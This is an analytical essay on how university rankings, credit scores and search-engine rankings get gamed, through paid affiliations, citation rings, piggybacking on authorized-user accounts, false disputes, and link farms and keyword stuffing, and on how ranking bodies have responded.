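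After the Shanghai Ranking stopped counting these researchers' secondary affiliations, some universities sought primary ones. In 2023 it emerged that the University of Córdoba had suspended a very productive chemist for 13 years without pay for listing King Saud University as the main affiliation while holding a full-time post in Córdoba. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that highly cited researchers began cutting ties with Saudi universities after press investigations into payments for affiliations. It also describes an administrator who offered a researcher money for adding the researcher's name to papers. The researcher exposed the offer after the money never arrived.

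One popular remedy is to count only a paper's primary affiliations in rankings, as Lokman Meho, a librarian and information scientist at the American University of Beirut, suggested to Chemistry World. This would stop universities from improving their rankings by paying researchers to list them as secondary affiliations, but the Córdoba case suggests that some would pay more to be listed as the primary one.

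### Mass publication and citation rings

Meho and a colleague, Elie Akl, looked for universities whose output had grown too fast to explain easily. Their first study, in January 2025, found 80 that had at least doubled their number of articles between 2019 and 2023, while the global average rose by about 20%. At 14 of the 80, the share of papers whose first author came from the university had also fallen by more than 15 percentage points. In most sciences the first author does most of the work, so a steep fall suggests that the university is gaining its extra papers by joining papers led by researchers elsewhere.

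None of the 14 universities responded when Retraction Watch asked for comment, and Chandigarh University in India did not reply to Chemistry World either. Some innocent explanations therefore remain untested. Meho accepts that an ambitious university with new money will collaborate more widely, and that this alone lowers its share of first authors. An earlier version of the study used other thresholds and produced a slightly different list.

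Meho's larger follow-up compared 2018–19 with 2023–24. Of the 1,000 universities that published most, 98 had increased their output by over 140%, and in 16 of these, both first authorship and corresponding authorship (responsibility for dealing with the journal) fell steeply. A second database added two more universities. Nine of the 18 were in Saudi Arabia, seven in India, one in Lebanon and one in the United Arab Emirates.

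The Lebanese American University had the sharpest fall in first authorship, from 57% of its articles to 18%, while its output rose from 576 articles to 5,804. Multiplying output by first-authorship share gives only a rough idea of how much of the growth came from articles with its own first authors, because the two figures come from separate databases.

| | 2018–19 | 2023–24 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
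| First author from the university | 328 | 1,045 | 717 |
| First author from elsewhere | 248 | 4,759 | 4,511 |
| Total | 576 | 5,804 | 5,228 |

People from outside the university led 86% of its additional papers, though its own researchers also led about three times as many papers as before. In 2024 the university entered the Shanghai Ranking for the first time, in the 501–600 band.

The fall in first authorship can't count as a discovery about these 18 universities, because Meho chose them for it. The other anomalies are more informative:

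- The number of authors at the 18 who published at least 40 articles in a year rose from 29 to 392, while the number in the rest of the world doubled.
- Of 425 productive authors who first published with one of the universities in 2023, 37% were affiliated with at least two of them at once.
- The number of their papers among the 2% most cited in the world rose from 706 to 7,683, an increase of 988%, while their total output grew by 326%.

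Citation rings may explain part of the last increase. Meho counted the institutions that supplied at least 1% of the citations to each university's most-cited papers. Each university had 17 such institutions on average, and more than half of them were other members of the 18-university group. For universities such as MIT and Princeton, the main sources were mostly places like Harvard and Cambridge. Researchers who work together naturally cite each other, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone agreed to trade citations, but it's odd for universities in four countries that had hardly collaborated five years earlier.

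The evidence is more direct for the Saveetha Institute of Medical and Technical Sciences in Chennai. Chemistry World reports that its dental college published papers undergraduates had written as part of their exams, and that excessive self-citation appeared to be partly behind the college's ranking as India's top dental school in 2023 and 2024. Journals retracted at least 80 Saveetha papers in 2024 and another 90 in the first six weeks of 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *As Springer Nature journal clears AI papers, one university’s retractions rise drastically* (2025).

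Saveetha also shows how little may be achieved just by removing poor journals from databases. In 2018–19, more than three-quarters of its articles were in journals that the two main databases, Scopus and Web of Science, later removed for poor standards. By 2023–24, the share had fallen to 8%. Over the same period, its total output more than tripled, to over 10,000 articles. Retractions rose from one in 2018–19 to 154 in 2022–23. The institute had apparently found enough other journals that the databases still accepted.

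Some of the universities that climbed fastest have since fallen. Two Vietnamese universities, Duy Tan and Ton Duc Thang, had reached the 601–700 band of the Shanghai Ranking by 2021, partly by giving secondary affiliations to foreign researchers. After public criticism and action by regulators, their output dropped, and by 2023 they were out of the ranking. Taif University, in Saudi Arabia, went from 480 articles in 2018 to 4,673 in 2022, but its output halved the next year, and it fell from the 201–300 band to 401–500 in 2024. Such a sudden drop suggests that much of the output hadn't come from laboratories the university had built and researchers it had trained.

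### An index of research risk

In 2025 Meho turned some of these signs into a score, the Research Integrity Risk Index or RI². The first version used a university's retractions per 1,000 articles and the percentage of its articles in journals that the databases had removed. It divided each figure by the highest found among the 1,000 universities that published most, and took the average:

RI² = (retraction rate ÷ 26.82 + removed-journal share ÷ 15.35) ÷ 2

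A university with 5 retractions per 1,000 articles and 3% of its output in removed journals would score 0.19, the average of 0.186 for retractions and 0.195 for removed journals. That score falls in the "high risk" tier, which ran from 0.174 to 0.252. Higher scores were a "red flag", and lower ones fell into the watch list, "normal variation" or "low risk" tiers.

Seventeen of Meho's 18 universities got a red flag, and the other was rated high risk. This is weaker support for the index than it appears, because Meho designed it after finding unusual numbers of retractions and removed journals at the same universities. A better test would be whether the index picks out universities that investigators later catch by other means. Meho's own employer was also one of the well-behaved universities used for comparison, and it competes for students in Beirut with the Lebanese American University.

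Meho set the red-flag threshold so that the worst 5% of the 1,000 universities would exceed it, which produces 50 red flags regardless of how many universities cheat. When Meho extended the index to 1,500 universities, 121 were red-flagged, including 32 in India and 21 in Saudi Arabia, according to Science Chronicle (2025). If 50 of those were in the original 1,000, about 71 of the 500 added universities, or one in seven, exceeded the same threshold. Universities that publish less therefore looked worse on these measures, though a few retractions can also change a small university's rate substantially.

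Akkawi, in *Rethinking the RI² Index*, raises concerns about an integrity score that uses only two indicators, retractions and papers in journals that databases have dropped. Both have weaknesses. Databases drop journals for reasons that range from careless editing to fraud. Papers are usually retracted only after somebody finds a problem, so a university whose researchers publish in vigilant journals can have more retractions than one whose bad papers nobody reads. Moho Amer (2026), in *Moroccan Universities Face Research Integrity Concerns in New Global Index*, reports that all 12 Moroccan universities in the index fall outside its two lowest-risk tiers. When a whole country does badly, the score may reflect which journals its researchers can afford or get into, as well as how their universities behave.

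Meho revised the index in September 2025. The changes, listed in fraudfactor's *RI² Updated*, included a third indicator, for self-citation, separate treatment of different fields, a cap on extreme values and coverage of 2,000 universities. The American University of Beirut's *About RI²* describes the index as "diagnostic, not punitive" and a red flag as a reason to investigate rather than an accusation. Ofsted used its list of schools that were losing too many pupils in the same way, but newspapers and rival universities may not be as careful with the index.

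Meho calls the indicators hard to game, and this is probably true of retractions in the short run, because journals decide on them. But a university could lower its self-citation rate by trading citations with a partner, as the citation rings appear to do already. If governments start to punish universities for red flags, universities will also have less reason to report their own researchers' bad papers to journals.

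### Why admissions are a poor guide

U.S. News has said that fewer than 0.1% of schools a year tell it that they have misreported data. This sounds reassuring, but it measures how many schools own up. The relationship is

share that admit misreporting = share that misreport × chance that a misreporting school admits it that year

The published number of schools that confess to misreporting each year could reflect either rare or widespread misreporting. Suppose there are 1,500 schools. If 0.1% of them misreport and all of those confess, there will be one or two confessions a year. If 5% (75 schools) misreport and each has a 2% chance of confessing in a given year, there will also be one or two.

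The known cases suggest that a school reporting false figures is unlikely to admit it in any one year. Claremont McKenna's figures were false for more than six years before the college disclosed this, and in each of the earlier years it would have counted among the 99.9%. Columbia reported the same student-faculty ratio, 6 to 1, every year from 2008, and conceded a problem with its data only after one of its professors had published about 20 pages on it.

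That ratio is also the best evidence that bending the rules is common. The guidelines say to count graduate students unless they are in stand-alone graduate programmes. Thaddeus found that Columbia had left them out, and that all of the top ten universities appeared to do the same. At Johns Hopkins the ratio improved from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1 in a single year, almost certainly because the university changed how it counted. Many less prestigious universities followed the guidelines and looked worse for it. Ten top universities can't establish a rate for the whole country, and the ratio carried only 1% of the weight. But if Thaddeus is right, all ten reported at least one wrong figure, in a year when fewer than one school in a thousand officially admitted to doing so.

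None of the American cases came to light through a routine check by U.S. News. Claremont McKenna and Temple reported themselves, Watt described Clemson's methods publicly to fellow data specialists, and one of Columbia's own mathematicians examined its figures. Journalists and disappointed recipients revealed the Saudi payments. Nearly all of these disclosures depended on an insider with access to the facts and a reason to talk, or on a university publishing a second set of figures it could have withheld.

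### New checks on the data

Temple now has a data verification unit, which checks figures from across the university before they go to ranking organisations. It matters that the unit sits outside the business school, because Fox once had a committee to check its rankings data, and an investigation by the law firm Jones Day found that the dean and other staff had caused it to disband in about 2013. U.S. News asks a senior official at each school to vouch for the data. This may deter carelessness, but it would have been little use at Fox, where the dean was running the fraud.

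Columbia began publishing Common Data Sets in 2022, which lets outsiders compare its figures with other sources and makes some errors hard to miss. For example, the form groups faculty by highest degree, so a university can't easily claim that 100% have doctorates while listing dozens who don't.

U.S. News's main response was to use more federal data. A university takes a greater legal risk by lying to the government than to a magazine, and federal figures would have exposed Columbia's 1,500 missing part-time teachers. They would not have helped with the instruction spending or the graduation rate, because Columbia had reported the same figures to the government. They also don't affect the survey, which is still worth 20% of the score, according to UCLA Alumni's *UCLA's no. 2 public school ranking*. The new earnings figures come from the Department of Education, so a university can't make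 them up, but it could still raise them by admitting students already likely to earn more.

SCImago, which ranks universities globally, now publishes indicators of research-integrity risk for the universities in its ranking. The indicators appear on a separate platform and do not affect a university's rank.

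## Borrowing and editing a credit history

Borrowers have less control over their credit scores than American universities have over their rankings, because universities supply many of the figures used to rank them. Lenders report on their customers' accounts to three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and a formula turns each person's record into a score. To raise that score without becoming a safer customer, a borrower has to change what lenders report or persuade a bureau to delete some of it.

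A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. *Credit Where None is Due* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes a typical model, which Federal Reserve staff built to study commercial scores. The model counts borrowers as bad risks if any of their accounts goes 90 days overdue within the next 18 months. The best-known commercial score comes from FICO, a company called Fair Isaac until 2009, and runs from 300 to 850.

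Scoring companies keep their formulas secret but publish the main inputs. According to *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019), payment history and outstanding debt explain more than 65% of the variation in scores, and the age of a person's accounts explains another 15%. New accounts, types of credit and recent applications also count. American scores can't use information outside the credit report, such as salary or occupation, but some lenders in Kenya have scored people on how they use their phones.

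### Changing the habit or the record

At a congressional hearing in July 2008, Representative Gresham Barrett said that the acts behind a high score "basically constitute sound financial behavior" (House Committee on Financial Services, *What Borrowers Need to Know About Credit Scoring Models and Credit Scores*, 2008). This is often true. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior*, by Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, reports an experiment with over 400,000 people with student loans. Those who received messages telling them they could look up their FICO score made fewer late payments, and their higher scores reflected that improvement.

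Other methods change only the record. Card issuers usually report a customer's balance once a month, around the billing date. Suppose someone with a $2,000 limit spends $1,500 every month and always pays in full. The record shows 75% of the limit in use. If the customer pays $1,400 two days before the billing date, it shows 5%, and the score will probably rise. This is gaming, because the customer is no more likely to repay than before, although 5% is arguably a fairer description of someone who never carries a debt.

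Credit scores depend heavily on the share of the limit in use. Among people in Avery and colleagues' data who had only accounts of their own, those using less than a quarter of their card limits averaged 851 on VantageScore, a rival to FICO that then ran up to 990. Those using three-quarters or more averaged 626. Much of that gap reflects real trouble with debt, so a well-timed payment wouldn't close all of it.

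Opening another card also lowers the share of available credit a borrower is using. *Building Credit Histories* (2025) finds that when a borrower opens an additional card, existing lenders typically raise their own limits too. Someone who owes $1,000 on a card with a $2,000 limit is using 50% of their credit. If they open a second card with a $2,000 limit and the first lender raises its limit by $500, the same debt is about 22% of their total limit. According to the paper, existing lenders raise their limits because they take another lender's offer as a good sign about the borrower. They may be right to do so if the new lender checked the borrower carefully.

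### Renting a stranger's history

An authorized user can use another person's credit card without being liable for the bill. In the 1970s, women complained to the Federal Reserve that they couldn't get credit because lenders reported accounts held jointly with their husbands in the husband's name alone. A 1975 rule, Regulation B, therefore required lenders to report a spouse who was an authorized user, and to consider that account's history when the spouse applied for credit.

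Lenders generally reported every authorized user without saying which ones were spouses. FICO couldn't tell a spouse from a stranger, so it gave authorized-user accounts the same weight as a person's own. The user's credit record also showed the account's full history, however recently the user had joined. Someone added in March to a card opened 20 years earlier could have a 20-year history by the summer.

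Firms began selling places on cardholders' accounts in 2007, more than three decades after the rule. Avery and colleagues cite industry sources who put the price at $1,000 to $2,000 per place, of which the cardholder could earn about $200 a month. The customer received neither a card nor the account number, so they couldn't spend anything. Like the PiXL network in English schools, the firms were intermediaries, but they also supplied the good record. They looked for accounts between two years and several decades old, often with limits above $50,000.

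The customer was paying in large part for the account's age, and conventional scores may give age too much weight. *Credit Scores* (2024) compares these scores with a machine-learning model that predicts default more accurately. The length of a person's credit history accounts for 15% of the variation in conventional scores but only 8% in the model's rankings. The amount owed accounts for 30% and 49%, respectively.

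### What one borrowed account is worth

To find out how much renting an account could help, Avery and colleagues added one imaginary account to each of 232,467 real credit records from June 2003. The account was opened in March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. Its age and limit were better than those of about 90% of accounts, so the results are close to the largest effect a single account could have.

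The scores in the table are percentiles, not FICO points. A score of 38 means 38% of people score the same or lower. One percentile point equals roughly five FICO points.

| Borrowers | Average score before | Average gain | Subprime borrowers who moved up a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 28% |
| Oldest account under two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 43% |
| Two accounts or fewer | 44.6 | 19.4 | 50% |
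| Two or more late payments in two years | 11.3 | 5.8 | 8% |

People whose oldest account was less than two years old rose from the 38th percentile to the 60th on average, or about 110 FICO points. About a third of borrowers in the near-prime category, which is just above subprime, became prime. These changes matter because lenders often set their terms by category.

Renting a history worked much less well for people who had recently missed payments. One excellent account has a large effect on a score when the formula has little other information, but it can't cancel out two recent missed payments. About 1% of people lost points. The model uses a separate formula for people with very few accounts, and the extra account could move someone with an old unpaid debt to a formula that penalized the debt more.

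The simulation measures how much people could gain by renting accounts. Avery and colleagues did not estimate how many people rented them, and considered it difficult if not impossible to find out from the bureaus' records. Ordinary authorized-user accounts had a much smaller effect. They raised the scores of the people who had them by an average of half a percentile point, and the median change was zero.

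### FICO closes the gap and reopens it

FICO responded within months of the first rental firms appearing. In June 2007 it announced that the next version of its score, FICO 08, would no longer consider authorized-user accounts (Inman, 2007). A company spokesman told American Banker that major lenders had asked for protection from the practice, known in the trade as piggybacking. John Ulzheimer, a former FICO manager, blamed the lenders because they could have asked authorized users how they were related to the cardholder.

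That criticism seems fair. One extra box on the form would have let FICO count spouses and ignore strangers, though strangers could have lied when filling it in. Without the box, FICO had to treat all authorized users alike. It estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorized users.

Some lenders then objected to the remedy, telling FICO that equal-credit law required them to count these accounts, especially for spouses, according to American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08*. Using a score that left them out could have put a lender in breach of the 1975 rule. At the end of July 2008, FICO announced that it would restore the accounts. FICO's *Fair Isaac Innovation Will Restore Authorized User Accounts* (2008) says the company's scientists had found a way to do this while "materially reducing" the effect of tampering.

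FICO kept the method secret. American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* reports that authorized-user accounts moved scores much less under the new version than under older ones, when a good account could add as much as 400 points. Gains that large must have been very rare, since the average gain in the Federal Reserve simulation was equivalent to about 35 FICO points.

FICO itself gave a more modest estimate in court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, sued RCA Credit Services, a credit-repair firm that had promised piggybacking would lift customers' scores into the 700s. Duque-Ribeiro recounts in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization* that a FICO scientist testified, using simulations, that good accounts rarely raised low scores that high in a short time. The court ruled against the firm, in part for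 exaggerating how well piggybacking worked, and ordered it to repay money.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether FICO's fix worked. After FICO 08 came out, a man who sold places on accounts insisted that his product still raised scores every day, in a comment on *Revisiting FICO 08 Piggybacking*, a post on the personal-finance blog Consumerism Commentary. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but another reader suggested a plausible reason he might be right, which was that many lenders still used older versions of the score. FICO could not make lenders switch, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy most ordinary American mortgages from lenders, kept requiring pre-2008 versions for well over a decade.

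Authorized-user accounts still affect credit scores. Experian's *Will Being an Authorized User Help My Credit* says a good payment history on such an account counts toward the user's scores, although some models leave out the account's age.

### Why the accounts carry information

FICO could have avoided the problem by ignoring these accounts, as VantageScore already did. To estimate how much this would reduce a score's accuracy, Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without the accounts and checked how well it predicted who would repay new debts.

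They measured accuracy with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It measures how far the percentage of bad borrowers who score below a cutoff exceeds the percentage of good borrowers who do, using the cutoff that makes this difference largest. A perfect scoring model would get 100 and a useless one 0.

| Borrowers | With authorized-user accounts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.1 | 57.0 |
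| Two accounts or fewer | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| Married | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Single | 52.9 | 53.9 |
| Under 30 | 47.9 | 48.0 |

The overall loss is tiny, but it is larger for people with few accounts, because a formula has less data to use. The likely reason for any loss is that couples who share a card usually share much else, so one partner's record helps predict whether the other will pay. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Debt Burdens Among Credit-Linked Consumers in the United States* (2026) found that pairs of people of similar age who lived in the same neighbourhood and shared at least one account had higher scores and fewer late payments than other people. A spouse's income can cover the bills when someone loses a job, although people with good records may also be more likely to share accounts.

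The figures by marital status fit this explanation. Leaving out the accounts made the model less accurate for married people and slightly more accurate for single people, whose shared accounts presumably belonged to parents or friends. The differences are small, and a second measure of accuracy changed only very slightly in the same directions, so this is weak evidence at most.

The records also date from 2003 and 2004, before the rental firms appeared, so they show how predictive the accounts were when hardly anyone had a reason to fake one. If renting had become common, the accounts would have been less predictive, and the case for dropping them would have been stronger.

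### Children on their parents' cards

Most people who benefit from someone else's credit history don't pay for it. Parents add their teenage children to a credit card as authorized users, sometimes from the age of 13, and the children start adult life with a good credit record. Researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison call this "nepo credit". Their analysis of 16 years of credit data, reported in Money (2026), found that about 16% of 21-year-olds were authorized users, nearly twice the share in 2010.

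People added to someone else's credit account had scores about 30 points higher than others their age. The gap ranged from 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been on the account. They were also 2.7 percentage points more likely to get a car loan and 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage. A score 30 points higher would save an estimated $13,265 in interest on a 30-year mortgage of $350,000.

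The researchers then compared these young people with others who had earned the same initial score themselves, using later repayment as an audit measure. If the borrowed history had been as informative as a person's own, the two groups should have fallen behind at the same rate. Instead, the authorized users were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to be at least 90 days late on a debt, and those with the longest borrowed histories were 1.7 to 1.9 points more likely. Their scores fell to a more accurate level over a few years, but by then many had already bought a car or a house.

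The parents may not have meant to deceive a lender, and the children may have learned something about managing money. But the children's scores rose by more than their ability to repay did, so this is gaming on the broad definition, and it is probably far more common than renting. This suggests that FICO was guarding against the smaller source of error, since a formula that gives full credit to "genuine" family members will leave most of the error in the score.

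The advantage may not disappear completely. *Born to be Subprime* also finds that inherited credit histories raise people's first scores, and that first scores are very persistent and affect who later gets a mortgage. Someone who starts with a low score gets less credit and therefore has fewer chances to build a good record. A borrowed history could give a careful young person the chance to build a record that justifies their score.

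### Disputing true debts

A rented account helps people with bad credit records least, and they have more to gain from deleting negative entries. In Avery and colleagues' sample, people with no late payments in the previous two years ranked at the 62nd percentile on average, and people with one ranked at the 21st. Other differences between the groups contribute to this gap, but no added account came close to closing it.

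The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives everyone the right to dispute an entry. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and must delete whatever it can't verify. But if a victim of identity theft sends proof of identity, an official identity-theft report and a statement that the debt isn't theirs, the bureau must block the entry within four business days. It can restore the entry if it finds that the person misrepresented the facts.

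These rules exist because real errors are common. A 2013 FTC study found that about one in five consumers had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute, and for about one in twenty consumers the correction was large enough to affect the terms of a loan. A bureau that treated every dispute as a trick would harm many honest people.

Credit washing is the credit industry's term for filing false identity-theft claims to remove accurate debts from a credit report. The false claims use the same form as true ones. In 2022 the FTC sued Turbo Solutions, a Texas credit-repair firm, alleging that it had filed such claims through the commission's website. Credit washing is falsification, unlike renting an account, where the history that the bureau records is real.

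The complaint marks a change from the commission's earlier cases. Duque-Ribeiro describes how, in October 2008, the FTC and 24 state agencies took action against 33 credit-repair organisations for allegedly deceiving customers by claiming they could remove negative entries that were accurate and recent. Turbo Solutions, by contrast, allegedly deceived the bureaus on its customers' behalf. It isn't clear how common false identity-theft reports are. A successful one leaves a record that looks just like that of someone who never missed a payment, and a rise in reports might simply mean that more people are having their identities stolen.

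### Loans that exist to be repaid

About one American in five has a subprime score, according to Financial Health Network's *Credit Builder Loans and Rent Reporting a Study with Self* (2025), and companies can legally sell them products meant to improve it. With a credit-builder loan, the lender puts, say, $600 into a locked account, and the customer receives the money only after paying off the loan over 12 months. The lender reports each payment to the credit bureaus. Since the customer can't use the money until the loan is paid off, the main benefit is the payment record.

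If credit-builder loans raised scores as advertised, it would be hard to say whether taking one was gaming, because a year of regular payments might teach someone to budget or might only make them look as though they had learned. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues tested such a loan in an experiment that encouraged a randomly chosen group of people to take one. On average, the loan had no effect on their credit scores.

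The average combines different effects on different people. The loan caused some customers to fall behind on existing debts because they could not afford even a modest extra monthly payment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in 2020 that, in the same trial, scores rose by 60 points more among people without existing loans than among people who had them. Like the rented account, the loan helped most when the credit bureau had the least information about the borrower. The people most likely to want a better score are often already struggling with debt, and the loan either did not help them or made their position worse.

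### Lenders and the 620 cutoff

Lenders can also game a borrower's credit score. In 2007 the credit-rating agency Fitch examined defaulted subprime mortgages and found authorized-user accounts on the credit records of high-scoring borrowers. Avery and colleagues note that Fitch took this as evidence that lenders had checked borrowers poorly. A lender had less reason to ask why someone with no cards of their own had a 20-year credit history if it planned to sell the loan rather than keep it.

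By the early 2000s, lenders were selling most subprime mortgages to firms that bundled them into securities for investors. The investors never met the borrowers and judged the loans mainly by figures such as the credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value, in effect scoring the lender's work. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had advised lenders to be cautious with borrowers who scored below 620, and 620 became a rule of thumb for the wider market.

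In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig (2010) compared loans to borrowers with credit scores on either side of 620. They focused on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave little proof of income. A lender could still learn a lot about these borrowers by asking questions, but investors would never see the answers. If loans above 620 were easier to sell, lenders had less reason to ask.

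There were about twice as many of these loans just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above the cutoff defaulted 10% to 25% more often, even though a borrower with a score of 621 should normally be very slightly safer than one with 619. The bunching came from lenders changing which people they approved. Borrowers raising their scores can't explain it, because the distribution of scores in the general population is smooth around 620.

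Keys and colleagues also used natural experiments in Georgia and New Jersey, which briefly had strict laws against predatory lending that made subprime loans harder to securitize. While those laws were in force, both the jump in lending at 620 and the difference in defaults shrank.

Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders checked less above 620 but dispute the reason. Careful checking costs about the same for every applicant but is worth more when the applicant is risky, so a sensible lender might investigate only applicants below some score, and could have taken 620 from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's advice. Borrowers just below the cutoff who passed the extra checks would then be safer than those just above it, even if the lender sold none of its loans.

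The original study was vulnerable to this objection because its data covered only loans that lenders had securitized, so it couldn't show directly that loans above 620 were more likely to be sold. Bubb and Kaufman included loans that lenders had kept, and found jumps in lending and defaults at 620 without a matching jump in the share of loans sold. Keys, Seru and Vig replied in 2012 that their explanation holds for low-documentation subprime loans, where a lender's own checks matter most.

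The graph at 620 therefore doesn't prove that securitization made lenders careless. Both sides agree that lenders used the cutoff to decide when to stop investigating an applicant, and that borrowers just above it were riskier than their scores implied.

### Default models that stopped working

Uday Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) looked for the same change in behaviour without relying on the cutoff, using securitized subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006 (*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*). As securitization grew, lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the information they passed on to investors. The rates therefore reflected less of what else lenders knew about borrowers, and became worse predictors of default.

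Suppose 100 borrowers with a score of 640 get loans in the late 1990s. The lender has met them all, and has turned away most applicants whose jobs looked insecure. Eighty have steady work and a 5% chance of default, and the other 20 have insecure work and a 20% chance. The lender can expect eight of the 100 loans to fail. A statistician who sees only the scores concludes that a score of 640 means an 8% risk.

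By 2005 the lender sells its loans and no longer asks about jobs, so the next 100 borrowers are split evenly between the two groups. The statistician's model still predicts eight failures, but the expected number is now 12.5, even though every score is still 640 and correct.

Rajan and colleagues found this kind of failure in real loans. A model fitted to a period when lenders securitized few loans predicted too few defaults once they securitized many. Falling house prices also caused many defaults that nobody had predicted, which could explain part of the shortfall. But falling prices can't explain why interest rates had stopped reflecting what lenders knew about borrowers while prices were still rising.

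The model's errors were worst for the borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most. A regulator who used the model to set how much money banks should hold against losses would have asked for too little, especially from the banks with the most loans to these borrowers.

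## Manufacturing links and pages for search engines

A higher position in search results brings a website more visitors, who may buy something or click on an advertisement. Owners can often create the evidence for a higher ranking themselves, because search engines judge a page largely by its text and by the other pages that link to it, and anyone can publish pages. Unlike a borrower who rents a place on someone else's credit card, they don't have to find a stranger with a good record.

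### Ranking by words

Early search engines mostly ranked pages by how well their words matched the query. Brin and Page (1998) described the weaknesses of this approach in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, which introduced Google, the search engine they were building at Stanford. A standard formula gave the highest score to the page whose mix of words was closest to the query, which was often a very short page. A search for "Bill Clinton" on one major engine returned a page with a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks".

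Word matching also encouraged keyword stuffing, or filling a page with the terms people search for. If an engine scored each page by the share of its words that appear in the query, a 500-word guide that mentioned "running shoes" ten times would score 4% for the query "running shoes", while a page that only repeated the phrase would score 100%. To avoid putting readers off, page owners could hide the extra words, for example by using white text on a white background. Brin and Page observed that descriptive tags, which browsers don't display, had largely failed as a guide to a page's content because people abused any text that readers couldn't see.

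By the late 1990s, many companies specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. One of the first engines, the World Wide Web Worm, had appeared only in 1994. Commercial addresses grew from 1.5% of web servers in 1993 to over 60% in 1997, which meant that far more site owners had something to sell.

### Ranking by links

Google's main innovation was PageRank, which treats a link as an endorsement and gives more weight to endorsements from pages that are themselves well endorsed. If pages T₁ to Tₙ link to page A, and C is the number of links on each of them, then

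PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

Brin and Page usually set d, the damping factor, to 0.85. They compared the formula to a bored person who keeps clicking on random links but has a 15% chance at each page of giving up and starting again somewhere else. A page gets a high score if this person would often land on it.

A page with no links pointing to it scores 0.15. If someone creates 100 such pages, each with a single link to the same target, the target scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × 0.15 = 12.9, or 86 times as much as an unlinked page. The table compares this with other ways of getting links.

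| What links to the target | Target's score | Multiple of an unlinked page |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 1 |
| One unlinked page with no other links on it | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| 100 unlinked pages with ten links each | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| 100 unlinked pages with no other links on them | 12.9 | 86 |
| One page that scores 12.9, with no other links on it | 11.1 | 74 |

A link farm is a group of pages that exist only to link to other pages. People also pay for links because, as the last row shows, one link from a prominent page can raise a page's score nearly as much as a whole farm. PageRank was only one factor in Google's ranking, so a score 86 times higher did not guarantee a place near the top. Google also treated the words in a link as a description of the page it pointed to, so whoever controlled the links could choose the description.

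Brin and Page expected links to be harder to fake than words, because a site like Yahoo was unlikely to link to a worthless page. They also described a version of PageRank that they thought could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". It would give the basic score of 0.15 only to selected pages, so a link farm with no links from those pages would score zero and have nothing to pass on. But this would not stop the owner of a selected page from selling a link. PageRank worked well in 1998 partly because people had mostly made links for readers. Once links affected rankings, people also had a reason to make them for search engines.

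### Link sellers and J.C. Penney

A market in links appeared within a few years. In 2002 an Oklahoma company called SearchKing began selling advertising links on sites with high PageRank. Google lowered SearchKing's own PageRank, and SearchKing sued. A federal court dismissed the case in 2003, ruling that a PageRank was an opinion protected by the right to free speech.

Google's current spam policies ban buying or selling links to influence rankings. They also ban excessive link exchanges ("link to me and I'll link to you"), which work much like the citation rings among universities. Google accepts that paid links are a normal part of advertising, and allows them if the site labels them in the page's code as links that shouldn't count as endorsements.

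In the best-known paid-link case, the *New York Times* reported in February 2011 that the department-store chain J.C. Penney had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". It ranked above Samsonite for "Samsonite carry on luggage". An expert the paper consulted found about 2,000 pages where phrases like "evening dresses" linked to Penney's page for dresses, many of them on sites that had nothing to do with clothes. After the *Times* contacted Google, the company manually lowered Penney's rankings. Penney fell from first to 71st for the Samsonite search in two hours one evening.

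Penney said it had not authorised the links, and it fired its search consultants. Google had already caught violations involving Penney's site three times, yet the site still reached the top of the search results, and an outsider had to discover the links. As with Columbia's class sizes, anyone could have found the evidence, but finding it took days of work by someone with a reason to look.

### Panda and Penguin

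Google changed its formula later that month. The update, known as Panda, targeted sites with thin or copied content, including content farms, which published huge numbers of cheap articles on whatever people were searching for. Google said it noticeably affected 11.8% of American queries. Google checked the result against data from a browser extension that let people block sites they disliked. It had not used this data to design the update, so the check was independent. Panda dealt with 84% of the few dozen most-blocked sites.

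Google's Penguin update followed in April 2012. It demoted sites for keyword stuffing and manipulative links, and affected about 3% of queries in English. But it also meant that a competitor could try to lower a site's ranking by buying bad links to it. That October, Google introduced a tool that let owners disown links, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to discount bad links instead of demoting the whole site. This protects innocent owners but makes cheating less risky, because an owner whose purchased links are discounted loses only the money and can try again with links that are harder to recognise.

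### Pages by the thousand

In March 2024, Google announced bans on three more practices that it said had grown more popular. *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains each of them. Expired domain abuse is buying a lapsed web address for its reputation, as when a former medical site starts publishing low-quality casino pages. Scaled content abuse is producing many pages mainly to influence rankings, with little value for readers. Google already had a rule against automatically generating pages for this purpose, but it could no longer always tell whether a person or a program had written a page, so the new rule covers both.

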